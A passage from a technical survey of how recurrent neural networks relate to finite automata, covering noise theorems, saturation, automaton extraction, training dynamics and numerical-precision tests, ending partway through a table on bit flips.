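Casey's definition allows no mistakes. Maass and Orponen (1996), in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, studied a model with random noise in which the network may sometimes be wrong. A language is a set of strings, and it is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly those strings. A noisy network recognises a language with reliability $\eta > 0$ if it accepts every string in the language with probability at least $\tfrac12+\eta$ and every other string with probability at most $\tfrac12-\eta$.

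The same $\eta$ has to work for strings of every length. With $\eta=0.4$, for instance, the network must be right at least 90% of the time whether the string has ten symbols or ten billion.

Maass and Orponen proved that even arbitrarily small noise reduces recurrent networks to the power of finite automata. Without noise, the networks can be far more powerful, because a single number can store unlimited information in its digits. Maass and Orponen also showed that noisy networks can still recognise every regular language if the noise never exceeds a small enough bound.

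*On Probabilistic Analog Automata* (Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann, 2018) gives a short proof of a general version of the reduction to finite automata. Because of the noise, a string leads to a probability distribution over hidden states. We can measure the distance between two distributions by the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of hidden states.

Suppose the distributions after strings $u$ and $v$ are less than $2\eta$ apart. Reading more symbols cannot increase this distance, because the same updates and the same kind of noise act on both. The two acceptance probabilities therefore differ by less than $2\eta$ after any continuation. If the correct answers differed, the probabilities would have to be at least $2\eta$ apart. So the correct answer is the same for $u$ and $v$ after every continuation, and an automaton can use a single state for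 both.

The last step is to show that finitely many states are enough. The noise blurs the result of every update, so slightly moving the point where the update lands hardly changes the resulting distribution. We can therefore replace all possible landing points with a finite grid and round the probabilities of the grid points. Every distribution the network can produce is then close to one on a finite list. The argument requires a bounded set of hidden states and noise that is spread over a range of values, as Gaussian noise is.

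The resulting automaton may be large. For 100 units with noise of up to 0.002 in each, the cube-counting argument above gives an upper bound of about $10^{270}$ states. These results, like the theorem that every finite-precision network is a finite automaton, do not show that a trained network has learned the two-state automaton for parity.

### The stronger limit for Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise has no upper bound, and this greatly reduces what a network can do at every length. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag proved that a recurrent network with such noise can recognise a language $L$ if and only if

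$$L = E_1 \cup U^*E_2.$$

Here $U$ is the alphabet, $U^*$ is the set of all strings over it, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are finite sets of strings. A string belongs to $L$ if it is in $E_1$ or ends with a string in $E_2$. Whether a long string belongs to $L$ therefore depends only on its last few symbols. Such languages are called definite.

The language of binary strings that end with 0 is definite. An automaton needs very little memory to recognise strings that begin with 0, but that language is not definite, and neither is parity. In both cases, changing the first symbol of a long string reverses the correct answer without changing the last symbols.

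The limit holds for any network size, weights and Gaussian noise parameters, even if the network makes several updates for each input symbol. The proof is not specific to neural networks and works for almost any update rule on a bounded set of hidden states.

Its main step uses a condition due to the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin. Gaussian noise can carry the hidden state from anywhere to anywhere. As a result, there is a constant $c>0$ and a fixed distribution such that, at every step, the next hidden state comes from that distribution with probability $c$, whatever the current state and symbol are. When this happens, the new state contains no information about the past. After $r$ further symbols, anything that came before them can change the acceptance probability by at most

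$$(1-c)^r.$$

Once this is below $2\eta$, the earlier symbols cannot affect which answer is correct, so the language must be definite.

Michael Rabin had proved a version of this in 1963 for automata with finitely many states and random transitions, where every transition has a positive probability. The simplest case is a stored bit that flips with probability $p$ at each step. After $t$ steps it is correct with probability

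$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-2p)^t.$$

This approaches one half as $t$ grows for any positive $p$ below one half, so no fixed $\eta$ works for every $t$. The formula also holds for parity, because a wrong transition reverses every answer until the next wrong transition.

Maass and Sontag give a construction that works for definite languages despite the noise. The network passes the most recent symbols through a fixed number of layers and discards older ones. Multiplying all the weights by a large enough factor makes the effect of the noise as rare and small as required. Errors do not build up with the length of the string, because each symbol goes through a fixed number of noisy steps before it is discarded. A parity network, by contrast, has to carry its result through as many noisy steps as there are symbols.

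### How long a noisy network can last

Maass and Sontag conclude that their result severely constrains the construction of noise-robust recurrent networks. Networks can still stay correct on very long strings, because the theorem concerns strings of unlimited length and the failure it predicts can be extremely slow.

The table assumes a parity network that fully corrects any noise smaller than its margin. The noise is Gaussian and independent at each step, and only noise in one direction can make the network switch to the wrong parity. For different margins, measured in standard deviations of the noise, the table gives the chance that the noise crosses the margin and the sequence length at which the probability of a correct answer falls to 90%.

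| Margin in standard deviations | Chance of crossing per step | Chance of at least one crossing in a million steps | Average steps to first crossing | Steps until 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | almost 1 | 32,000 | 3,500 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.25 | 3.5 million | 390,000 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.001 | 1 billion | 110 million |
| 8 | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |

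With a margin of 5 standard deviations, about a quarter of all runs of a million steps would contain a crossing. At 8, the chance is less than one in a billion. A network that processed a million symbols per second would then run for an average of about 50 years before its first crossing. With 100 units that have the same margin and independent noise, crossings are about 100 times as frequent. The average wait falls to about 35,000 steps at 5 standard deviations, but is still about 16 trillion steps at 8.

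A modest reduction in noise can therefore make errors beyond the tolerance much rarer. For the two-unit parity network with $H=10$, the tolerance of 0.15 in $d$ is 5 standard deviations if the noise in $d$ has a standard deviation of 0.03, and 8 if the standard deviation is about 0.019. Reducing the noise by less than 40% thus makes these errors several hundred million times rarer. The guarantee no longer holds after such an error, although the network may still give the right answer.

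The same arithmetic explains why the results for bounded and unbounded noise differ. Gaussian noise cut off at 8 standard deviations is bounded, so a network with a large enough margin can compute parity on strings of any length. Without the cut-off, Maass and Sontag's theorem rules this out. But a test of a million steps would almost never distinguish the two networks, so a long successful run is compatible with the theorem.

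Maass and Sontag's theorem applies to any noise that can carry every hidden state into a common region. Bounded noise can do this if its range is wide compared with the space of hidden states, so bounding the noise is not always enough to avoid the theorem's limit on computation. A particular network's robustness depends on whether the noise can move its hidden state out of the correct region.

### Why rounding is a bounded error

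Rounding error counts as bounded noise as long as nothing overflows. The error in a unit's bfloat16 output is at most about 0.002 at every step. The error in the weighted sum is also bounded, by an amount that depends on the number and sizes of the terms.

We can check this for the two-unit parity network with $H=10$ if the computer performs every operation in bfloat16. The pre-activation of the second unit has four terms, and their absolute values add up to at most 45. Each term passes through at most four roundings, with a relative error of up to $2^{-8}$ each, so the error in the sum is below 0.8. The first unit has smaller terms and therefore a smaller bound. Subtracting 0.8 from the margin of 5 leaves 4.2. If each unit starts within 0.05 of its correct value, its next value differs from the correct one by at most

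$$s(-(4.2-20\times0.05))+0.002 \approx 0.041,$$

which is again within 0.05. So the network computes parity correctly on strings of any length, provided that the computer evaluates the logistic function accurately to the last digit of the format. This is a calculation for a hand-built network, and it does not carry over to a trained network whose margins are unknown.

Unlike random noise, rounding errors are also not independent. If the hidden state and the symbol repeat, so does the error, and a long run of zeros may push the state in the same direction at every step. A worst-case bound allows for this, but an average over independent random errors may not. Rare hardware faults that flip a sign or exponent bit are closer than rounding errors to the large deviations in Maass and Sontag's theorem.

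### Saturated networks

Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, reaches finite automata without adding noise, by letting the weights grow. If $f(x;\theta)$ is a network with input $x$ and weights $\theta$, its saturated version is the limit

$$\lim_{N\to\infty} f(x;N\theta).$$

Multiplying a nonzero pre-activation by a larger and larger $N$ pushes a logistic unit towards 0 or 1 and a tanh unit towards −1 or 1. In the limit, where the network is called saturated, a simple recurrent network with $k$ tanh units therefore has at most $2^k$ hidden states. Merrill proved that saturated simple recurrent networks recognise exactly the regular languages, as do saturated GRUs, which have gates that control how much of the old state to keep. The LSTM, another gated design, can also count, because the values in its memory cells can grow without bound.

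The limit is meant to exclude solutions that rely on fine numerical detail. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, points out that networks imitating a Turing machine by packing its whole memory into a few units would be highly sensitive to slight changes in the weights. Such solutions disappear when the weights grow.

Merrill's limit applies to one string at a time. For any chosen length, some finite multiple of the weights gives the right answer on all shorter strings, but the definition does not guarantee that one multiple works for every length. For tanh networks, the bound from the margin calculation fills this gap. If no pre-activation is exactly zero at any corner that the network should visit, the margin $m$ is positive. We can choose any $e$ below $m/R$, and for a large enough $N$

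$$1-\tanh(N(m-eR)) < e.$$

The network then stays within $e$ of the correct corners on strings of every length, with some room for bounded errors.

Trained weights may be below this level. For example, the saturated version of the two-unit network with $H=4$ is a perfect parity automaton, but the real network loses the parity during a run of zeros.

In experiments, trained networks have also done things that their saturated versions cannot. In *Theory of Saturated Neural Networks*, a later summary of the 2019 paper, Merrill reports that a simple recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM all learned the language $a^nb^nc$ when trained without regularisation. Each string in this language has some number of $a$'s, the same number of $b$'s and a final $c$, so recognising it for every $n$ requires counting. Saturated simple networks and GRUs cannot do this because they have finitely many states.

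With regularisation, the networks matched the theory, and only the LSTM showed the counting pattern. Merrill also found that noise during training seemed to make it harder for networks to learn strategies outside the saturated limit. Merrill concludes that the theory may be a better description of what regularised networks learn than of what networks learn in general. The unregularised networks' success on a finite range of $n$ shows that training can find solutions that saturation would destroy, but it does not prove that they count without limit.

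Merrill's 2021 survey also notes that weights tend to keep growing during training, which is a reason to expect some drift towards saturation. The growth measurements it cites come from T5, a transformer language model, not a recurrent network. The survey adds that growth can level off if the training steps shrink quickly enough. It also cites work on LSTM language models whose gates clustered tightly around discrete values, so partial saturation does occur in trained recurrent networks.

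### Applying the theorems to a trained network

All these theorems describe what robust computation requires. To find out whether a particular network is robust, one has to examine its weights and hidden states. Networks that fit their training data equally well can differ in robustness.

Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, tested whether networks with two tanh state units follow finite automata. They trained seven networks, each on a standard set of example strings that an automaton with two to five states can classify. They then divided the space of hidden states into a 200 by 200 grid, built the automaton that best described the network's behaviour at that resolution, and repeated this with a 500 by 500 grid. As the grid becomes finer, the size of the automaton built this way should level off if the network follows a finite automaton and keep growing if it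 does not.

Five of the seven networks appeared not to follow any finite automaton when they had just learned their training strings. For one of them, the description grew from 341 states on the coarse grid to 881 on the fine one, although three states are enough for its training strings. Two of the five settled into a small automaton with more training, but the other three had not after 10,000 passes through the data. Blair and Pollack describe the test as strong empirical evidence but not a proof.

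After pass 371, one of the networks classified all its training strings correctly, but the analysis on the fine grid produced automata with up to 2,564 states. After pass 372, the same analysis ended with four states, the smallest number that fits the data, although the weights had moved by a total distance of only 0.004.

By Casey's theorem, a network that does not follow a finite automaton cannot be performing a finite-state computation robustly, so its correct answers on the training strings did not guarantee correct answers on longer ones. After pass 372, the network did follow a four-state automaton, but this alone does not make it robust, because a perturbation that reversed the last small weight change would restore the earlier behaviour.

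## How training produces stable discrete states, and tests with added noise

Only some of Blair and Pollack's networks settled into a small automaton during training. Later experiments follow this process more closely and test the trained networks by running them on much longer strings, perturbing the hidden state, or replacing continuous values with discrete ones.

A network can pass one of these tests and fail another. The four-unit ReLU parity network is correct on strings of any length, but a single error of 0.001 eventually makes its answer wrong. A network that returns to the same "even" state whatever it reads recovers from every perturbation, but about half its answers are wrong. The two-unit parity network with $H=4$ becomes a perfect automaton if we replace its logistic units with on-or-off units, but the original network loses the parity during a run of zeros.

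### From a tree of states to an automaton

To see how a network learns an automaton, van Rossem and Saxe extracted one from their 100-unit ReLU network after every pass through the training data. They trained the network by plain gradient descent from small random weights, without regularization or added noise. To extract the automaton, they treated the hidden vector after each string as a state and counted two vectors as the same state if the distance between them was below a small cutoff.

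The network had few states at first, because small random weights send all strings to nearly the same vector. The states then spread out into a tree with a separate state for every string. A complete tree for training strings of up to 10 symbols has 2,047 states, including one for the empty string. At this stage the network had memorised its training data, but its answers on longer strings had not improved.

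When the training error was close to zero, states began to merge. After enough states had merged, every transition led to an existing state, so the automaton was finite. The error on longer strings then dropped suddenly, and at the same time for all tested lengths.

The final automaton still had far more than two states. Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard method for merging states that give the same outputs for every possible later input, reduced it to the two-state parity automaton.

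### When two states merge

Suppose two strings have the same parity, and the network answers correctly after the first but not after the second. Because the output changes continuously with the hidden state, moving the second hidden vector towards the first also moves its output towards the right answer. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the error by bringing the two vectors together.

Van Rossem and Saxe turn this idea into a small model of two nearby hidden vectors. The training data contain $N$ continuations that follow both strings. The model lets gradient descent adjust the two vectors and the output for each continuation directly, without the network's actual weights. Let $D_0$ be the initial squared distance between the vectors, $S_0$ the initial average squared difference between their outputs, and $Y$ the average squared difference between the correct outputs. The constant $k$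 measures how fast the hidden vectors learn relative to the outputs. The squared distance then approaches

$$D=\tfrac12A+\sqrt{\tfrac14A^2+NkY}, \qquad A=D_0-Nk\,\frac{S_0}{D_0}.$$

If the correct outputs differ after any of the continuations, $Y$ is positive and the vectors stay apart. If the outputs always agree, $Y$ is zero. The final squared distance is then $A$ if $A$ is positive. If $A$ is negative, the distance is zero and the states merge.

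The sign of $A$ depends on the initial weights. When these are small, each update shrinks the distance between two hidden vectors by an average factor $G<1$, so the vectors for long strings start out very close together. The condition for merging becomes roughly

$$C<N\,G^{\,n-m},$$

where $m$ is the length of the shorter string, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network. For parity, $n$ can be 0 because the network must already give an answer after the string itself. If $G$ is 0.5, one more symbol in the shorter string doubles the right-hand side, which has the same effect as doubling $N$.

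The experiments agreed with this picture. States for short strings often stayed separate, and states merged only above a certain string length. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights, accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from chance to perfect at a sharp boundary. All of these networks fitted their training data, including those that stayed at chance on longer strings.

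Van Rossem and Saxe also examined all 103,460 pairs of hidden vectors that had merged. In every pair, the two strings that produced the vectors required the same outputs after every possible continuation. For parity, about half of all string pairs meet this condition, so random mergers would have joined many strings of opposite parity.

The model may also explain why the tree appears first. A network applies its recurrent weights more times to a long string than to a short one, so the same change in the weights tends to move the long string's hidden vector further. Two vectors that will eventually merge can therefore move apart at first. In the experiments, this happened more often when the strings differed more in length.

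Networks with tanh units gave similar results, as did tasks based on random automata with up to seven states. The theory omits noise and regularization, so it shows how gradient descent alone can produce an automaton, but not how well that automaton withstands disturbances.

### What counts as merged

In the model, the distance between two merging vectors shrinks exponentially during training but never reaches zero, so an experiment needs a cutoff for counting them as merged. Van Rossem and Saxe use 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden vectors. This is far larger than a float32 rounding error and closer to the error from bfloat16, which can change a number by up to 0.4%.

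They also found that the average distance between hidden vectors never fell during training, so the mergers happened because particular groups moved closer together, not for the trivial reason that all the vectors did.

If two strings lead to exactly the same vector, the network must process them identically from then on, because it applies the same updates to the same numbers. When the vectors are only within the cutoff of each other, this holds only as long as later updates do not widen the gap too much. Inferring correct answers at every length from merged states therefore assumes that these gaps stay small, which the cutoff does not test.

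Merging also differs from contraction because it happens during training, not while a trained network reads symbols. In the four-unit ReLU network, all strings that end with the same transition lead to exactly the same vector, so the mergers are perfect, but the network never removes an error.

The successful runs at length 10,000 are some indirect evidence of stability. An error that grew by 1% at every step would be about $10^{43}$ times larger after 10,000 steps, so even float32 rounding errors would have become enormous. Errors in directions that affect the answer therefore probably do not grow steadily at that rate.

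Slower accumulation is harder to rule out. Suppose that at every step the four-unit network's active unit received a random error of up to 0.00000006, the size of float32 rounding near 1. After 10,000 steps, the total for the wrong state would typically be about 0.01. The network fails only when that total reaches about 1, so it would pass the test without correcting any errors. If all the errors had the maximum size and the same sign, the network would fail after about 5,800 steps.

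These figures are calculations for the hand-built network. Van Rossem and Saxe showed that their trained network learned parity and merged equivalent states, but they did not perturb its hidden states, so their results do not show how large an error it can remove.

### Noise during training

An earlier study tested recovery directly. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, trained networks of 20 tanh units with noise in every update:

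$$h_t=\tanh(Wh_{t-1}+Ux_t+b+h_{t-1}\circ X_t).$$

The vector $X_t$ contains a new random number for each unit, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in most experiments. The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying each unit's previous value by that unit's random number. The noise therefore has the same effect as making a different random change at every step to the weight from each unit to itself.

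Saturation protects a unit from this noise. Suppose a unit's previous value is close to 1, so the noise typically moves its pre-activation up or down by about 1. If the pre-activation is 0 without noise, the output varies between −0.76 and 0.76. If it is 4, the output stays between 0.995 and 0.9999. When a network's accuracy depends on a reliable value from the unit, moving the pre-activation far from zero can therefore reduce the training error.

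Regularization in these experiments penalised the absolute sizes of the weights, which pushed unneeded units towards zero. Noise of a constant size would work against this by disturbing those units too and pushing them towards saturation. Multiplying the noise by each unit's previous value solves this problem, because a unit at zero then receives no noise.

The trained networks behaved as expected from this reasoning. In a typical network, units took values across the whole range from −1 to 1 after training without noise, but stayed at the two extremes after training with noise. Units that the network did not need stayed close to zero.

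One task was Tomita 3, a standard small language whose strings over $a$ and $b$ never contain an odd run of $b$'s after an odd run of $a$'s. The network for this task used only 4 of its 20 units. Only 8 of the 16 possible sign patterns of these units occurred, and the hidden vectors with each pattern formed a compact cluster. On any given symbol, all the vectors in one cluster moved to the same next cluster. The resulting 8-state automaton reduced to 5 states, the minimum for this task, which included a separator symbol between strings.

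The clusters do not depend on an arbitrary grid laid over the hidden-state space. A later section discusses the common criticism that automaton extraction depends on such a grid. Oliva and Lago-Fernández also trained networks to add numbers in base 4. In the one they examined, 6 units were active and formed 14 clusters. Only one unit had substantial connections back to the recurrent layer, and it presumably stored the carry, the only information that addition needs from earlier digits.

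### Recovery after a perturbation

To test stability, Oliva and Lago-Fernández placed a network in one of its clusters, added Gaussian noise to the hidden state and let it read five more symbols. They used noise levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and tried every starting cluster with every five-symbol string. The average distance from the expected cluster centre fell to almost zero within a few steps. The network recovered even in trials where the noise pushed a unit's value outside the range from −1 to 1, beyond what a tanh unit can output.

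Even the smallest of these noise levels is about 25 times the largest error from storing a tanh unit's value in bfloat16, and the ratio is far larger for float32. Units are saturated near a cluster centre, so smaller errors should shrink as well. The networks should therefore remove a change in the last binary digit of a hidden value, although Oliva and Lago-Fernández did not test individual digits.

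Their measurements cover a single disturbance followed by normal updates, so they do not show the largest error that the networks could tolerate at every step. A rare failure might also not be visible in an average distance. To guarantee robustness, we would need to know the margin and the sizes of the recurrent weights, as in the earlier bound.

For each task, Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained 20 networks on strings of at most 100 symbols and tested each on 100 strings of a million symbols. They show these results for two tasks, and in both, the networks trained with noise stayed at 100% accuracy throughout. The computer rounded the hidden state at every step, but the rounding errors did not build up to a wrong answer in any of these runs.

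The two tasks were to recognize Tomita 3 and to recognize strings that start with $b$ and end with $a$. The second requires the network to remember the first symbol however long the string is. A standard LSTM started to make errors after about 300,000 symbols on Tomita 3, and much earlier on the second task.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of noise, because the two kinds of network also have different architectures. A fairer test would train the same tanh network with and without noise and apply the same perturbations to both. Oliva and Lago-Fernández report that ordinary recurrent networks also lose accuracy on longer strings, but they test perturbations only on networks trained with noise. They therefore show strong recovery only for this training method, and other trained networks may lack it.

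### How much saturation is enough

A network can absorb errors without being fully binary. In *Length Independent PAC-Bayes Bounds for Simple RNNs*, Mitarchuk, Lacroce and colleagues (2024) call a tanh network β-saturated if the absolute value of every unit is above some number β at every step. They derive a condition under which such a network is contractive near the hidden states it visits.

The slope of tanh at an output value $h$ is $1-h^2$. If every unit stays above β in absolute value, no slope exceeds $1-β^2$. The recurrent matrix can lengthen a small error by at most its spectral norm $\lVert W\rVert$, the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. The error therefore shrinks at every step if

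$$(1-β^2)\lVert W\rVert<1, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad β>\sqrt{1-\frac1{\lVert W\rVert}}.$$

The table shows the smallest output values that satisfy this condition, with the pre-activations that produce them.

| Spectral norm of $W$ | Smallest absolute output | Smallest absolute pre-activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.866 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.949 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 2.99 |

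A single small error then decays exponentially. Errors at every step could together push the hidden state out of the contractive region, so the state needs some margin inside it. Mitarchuk and colleagues prove that a small enough error in the biases has a bounded effect on strings of any length. For example, in a network with $\lVert W\rVert=4$ whose units always stay above 0.95, one choice of the theorem's constants allows a bias error of length 0.043, which moves the hidden state by at most 3.9 times that amount.

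If $\lVert W\rVert$ is below 1, the network is contractive everywhere, even without saturation. It then has only one attractor for each symbol, but parity needs two for the symbol 0. A parity network therefore has to amplify differences somewhere between those two attractors and suppress small errors around each.

The definition of β-saturation covers every unit, so it excludes the networks of Oliva and Lago-Fernández, in which most units stay near zero. But the weights of those units are also close to zero, so we can apply the condition approximately to the active units alone. Mitarchuk and colleagues also study a weaker form of saturation, in which each unit must reach an extreme value at least once in every window of a fixed number of steps. They report evidence of saturation in trained networks from the TAYSIR benchmark, so noise during training is probably not the only way to produce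 saturation.

### Why training from a saturated start can fail

Saturation protects a stored state but can prevent a network from learning. *On the Theoretical Limit of Gradient Descent for Simple Recurrent Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (Mitarchuk, Emonet and colleagues, 2024) identifies conditions under which gradient descent provably fails. The paper also gives an algorithm that turns any finite automaton into a simple recurrent network that computes exactly the same function, and the resulting networks meet those conditions. So gradient descent may be unable to make progress in such a network even if exact weights for the automaton exist.

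Saturation and finite precision can together stop learning. The output $h$ of a tanh unit rounds to exactly 1 when the pre-activation is above about 9.0 in float32, or above about 3.5 in bfloat16. If the slope is then computed as $1-h^2$, it is exactly zero and the unit passes back no gradient. In exact arithmetic the slope would be tiny but positive.

The same rounding helps a trained network, because small differences between pre-activations disappear when their outputs all round to 1. Training therefore has to reach the saturated regime without getting stuck there too early. Van Rossem and Saxe started from small weights, and Oliva and Lago-Fernández sometimes got better results when they started without noise and increased it gradually.

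### How often ordinary networks keep working on longer strings

A larger set of tasks shows how reliable training is without added noise. In *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2025) trained simple recurrent networks with 256 units on 27 tasks from benchmarks for software and hardware verification. The tasks come from formulas describing systems that run indefinitely, such as lifts and traffic lights, so each formula defines a set of infinitely long strings. The corresponding automaton accepts a string if, while reading it, the automaton passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

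A network can read only finite strings, so Pert and colleagues used infinite strings that start with a finite part $u$ and then repeat another part $v$ forever. They gave the network $u$, a separator and one copy of $v$. An ordinary finite automaton can again solve the resulting task.

The networks were trained on inputs of 2 to 64 symbols and tested on inputs of up to 512. On the longer inputs, 23 of the 27 networks were more than 99.9% accurate, two others averaged 99.8%, and the remaining two scored 81.5% and 76.8%. The original automata had between 3 and 105 states, and their size had no significant correlation with accuracy. Each task had only one training run, so these results do not show how much the outcome varies with the random initial weights.

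The two averages don't show how suddenly accuracy fell. Both networks were perfect on all lengths seen in training and on much longer inputs. One began to fail at length 345 and the other at 300, and the accuracy of both then dropped to 50%. Both would have scored perfectly on a test that stopped at length 256, four times the longest training input.

The two networks' accuracy on inputs of length 512 was also unstable during training. One reached 100% and later fell to chance, while the other moved back and forth between 100% and chance. Blair and Pollack observed similar changes from one training pass to the next. Both results show that a network can gain and lose correct long-term behaviour while it continues to fit its training data.

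The automata for both failed tasks have an accepting state that the machine can never leave, so the network must remember through all later symbols that it has reached that state. Pert and colleagues suggest that this may explain the failures but say this needs further investigation. A slow drift like that of the two-unit parity network with $H=4.6$ would produce the same pattern. Perturbing the hidden states of the failed networks, or measuring how those states move when the input repeats, could test this explanation.

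The 25 good results show that ordinary training often produces networks that work correctly on inputs much longer than those in training. Pert and colleagues did not perturb these networks, so we cannot tell from these results how many have states as stable as those of Oliva and Lago-Fernández's networks.

### Replacing a continuous memory with a discrete one

Another kind of test keeps a network's weights but replaces part of its computation with a discrete version. He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, did this with a recurrent controller of 256 gated units and an external memory. The controller moves three counters, called clocks, and stores a record under their current readings at every step. It can later look up the most recent record with a matching reading. Each clock combines five cycles of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions, so its readings repeat only after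 2,310 steps.

Training uses a relaxed version of the machine, in which each clock holds a probability distribution over its readings and a lookup returns a weighted average of stored records. This makes the computation smooth enough for gradient descent. At test time, each clock has a single reading, the machine carries out the controller's most probable move, and a lookup accepts only exact matches. Both versions use the same trained weights.

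He and Wu first used a plain version of this procedure, which gradually sharpened the distributions. In 17 of 97 training attempts, the relaxed machine was at least 99% accurate at length 40 but the discrete machine was not. Those controllers had learned to use intermediate values that disappeared in the discrete version. When the discrete machine fit the training lengths, it usually worked on longer inputs too. Of 20 such machines, 19 averaged at least 99% accuracy on lengths 41 to 500, and the other scored 98.5%.

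Lookups without an exact match are one source of the difference between the relaxed and discrete machines. At the start of training, if the clock readings are sharp and everything else is equal, a record that disagrees on just one of the five cycles receives about 0.0003 times the weight of an exact match. Such a record hardly affects the result when an exact match is present. When there is none, the weights still add up to 1, so the relaxed machine returns the nearest records at full strength, while the discrete machine returns nothing.

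He and Wu made two changes to bring the training and test versions of the machine closer together. A calibrated lookup multiplies the average by the probability that some acceptable record matches exactly, so records that nearly match contribute less as the distributions sharpen. In the last twelfth of training, the machine also makes discrete moves, while the gradient calculation still treats them as continuous. The two versions are then almost the same, apart from the gates that decide which records a lookup may return.

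The plain procedure solved 5 of 15 benchmark tasks, and the full procedure solved 9. The two corrections may not account for the whole improvement, because the full procedure also allowed more training attempts and changed the learning rate. Of the full procedure's 45 runs, 30 fitted the training lengths, and 27 of those averaged at least 99% on the longer inputs. Among LSTMs trained on the same data, 19 runs fitted the training lengths, and 12 of those averaged at least 99% on the longer inputs.

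In a separate experiment, He and Wu kept the clocks continuous at test time as well. All 15 runs fitted the lengths they were trained on. At length 500, accuracy fell to between 48% and 71% on the four tasks that need the external memory, but stayed above 99% on modular arithmetic, which does not need it. A blurred memory can thus be accurate enough for short inputs but fail on long ones.

A machine with discrete memory can still learn the wrong rule. Three machines trained to add binary numbers on inputs of up to 10 symbols used discrete clocks and exact lookups, and they answered correctly at those lengths. But they got none of 256 sums of two 100-bit numbers right. Machines trained on inputs of up to 20 symbols got at least 99.2% of the same sums right, so the first three had learned a different rule that worked on short inputs.

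The controller's 256 units also keep real-valued states in these tests, even when the clocks and lookups are discrete. One run learned to track a position on a cycle of five, which a five-state automaton can do, and had perfect accuracy at the training lengths. On longer inputs its accuracy declined with length, averaging 95.6% for 41 to 90 symbols and 50.1% for 441 to 490 symbols. He and Wu compare this steady decline to the behaviour of a graded quantity that the network carries from step to step.

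To discourage such solutions, they usually added noise to the controller's state during training. In the standard schedule, the noise started only after 7,000 of the 12,000 steps, which gave the controller time to find a procedure first. But noise was not essential, since without it 14 of 15 runs on five tasks still fitted their training lengths, and all 14 were at least 99% accurate at length 500. The discrete external memory may partly explain this, because it left the controller less to remember.

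### Noise in a simulated neural memory

He and Wu also replaced the symbolic clocks with simulated rings of neurons and ran the trained controllers on them without further training. A bump of activity on each ring marks the current position. Each ring has, by design, a fixed number of preferred positions, called wells, to which the bump returns after a small disturbance. The wells correspond to the separate regions in the hand-built automaton networks.

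Adding noise of strength 0.6 to every neuron did not change the controllers' outputs on any of the 720 test inputs from five tasks. In a test of the clocks alone, the bumps made no wrong moves in 32,000 steps at any noise level up to 0.8. At 0.9, errors appeared in 3% of steps. This steep rise fits the earlier calculation for Gaussian noise.

Without wells, the clocks made errors in 12% of steps at noise level 0.8. Even without noise, they made errors in 0.5% of steps, because each move carried the bump slightly too far or slightly short and nothing corrected its position. These tests measure the stability of a memory that He and Wu designed. He and Wu did not add the same noise to the controller's hidden state, which is the part that training produced.

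## Computations that depend on numerical precision

Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained networks with noise, and these networks recovered from disturbances far larger than rounding errors because their active units were saturated. A network without saturated units can still give correct answers, and it may store information in the low digits of its hidden state or even use rounding as part of the computation. Directly changing the digits or the arithmetic can show which digits a network uses, but adding Gaussian noise does not.

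### Tests that change the digits

The simplest test is to round the hidden state to a fixed number of significand digits after every update, then repeat the run with fewer digits. The effect of rounding depends on how the network stores its memory. The table gives calculated, not measured, values for the longest input that each of four hand-built memories handles correctly in three number formats.

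| Memory | bfloat16 (8 digits) | float16 (11 digits) | float32 (24 digits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-unit parity network with $H=10$ | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |
| Parity stored in a difference that halves at every step | about 8 | about 11 | about 24 |
| Counter that adds 1 at every step | 256 | 2,048 | 16,777,216 |
| Parity stored in the position of an entry equal to $2^{-t}$ after $t$ symbols | 133 | 24 | 149 |

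If the number of digits makes no difference, as in the first row, the computation does not depend on the low digits. A limit that rises in proportion to the number of digits suggests that information moves into lower digits at every step. A limit that doubles with each extra digit suggests a counter. In the last row, the limit comes from the exponent range, so a test that only shortened the significand would not detect it.

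Rounding can also make a network look better than it is. A logistic unit at 0.993 rounds to exactly 1 if we keep few enough bits, which removes its saturation error. Replacing the low bits with random ones avoids this. In float32, randomizing the last 16 of the 23 stored fraction bits changes a value between 0.5 and 1 by up to 0.004, without favouring any particular value. To test whether the network removes such errors, we can disturb one copy of it once, run that copy and an undisturbed one on the same string, and measure the distance between their hidden states. The network removes the error if the distance shrinks to zero, but if the distance stays constant, repeated errors may still add up even though the answers agree.

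A harsher test keeps only the sign of each unit and replaces its value with +1 or −1. If the answers stay correct, the signs and the weights are enough to determine the next state. A failure is harder to interpret, because setting a unit that normally stays near zero to ±1 is a large disturbance. Many of Oliva and Lago-Fernández's units stayed near zero because the network did not need them, so the test should leave such units unchanged. Passing the test does not prove that the original network is stable, as the two-unit parity network with $H=4$ showed.

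The arithmetic can change while the weight values stay the same. Renumbering the hidden units and rearranging the rows and columns of the weight matrices to match leaves the network mathematically identical but changes the order in which the computer adds the terms. Running the network on different hardware can have a similar effect. Netay (2025) notes in *Algorithms and data structures for automatic precision estimation of neural networks* that even a linear layer can give different results depending on whether the software multiplies and adds in one optimized operation or two. If the decoded states agree across all these versions, the network is robust to the differences on the tested strings.

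Flipping a randomly chosen bit is a different kind of test. The table shows its effect on a unit that stores 0.9 in float32.

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Last significand digit | 0.90000004 |
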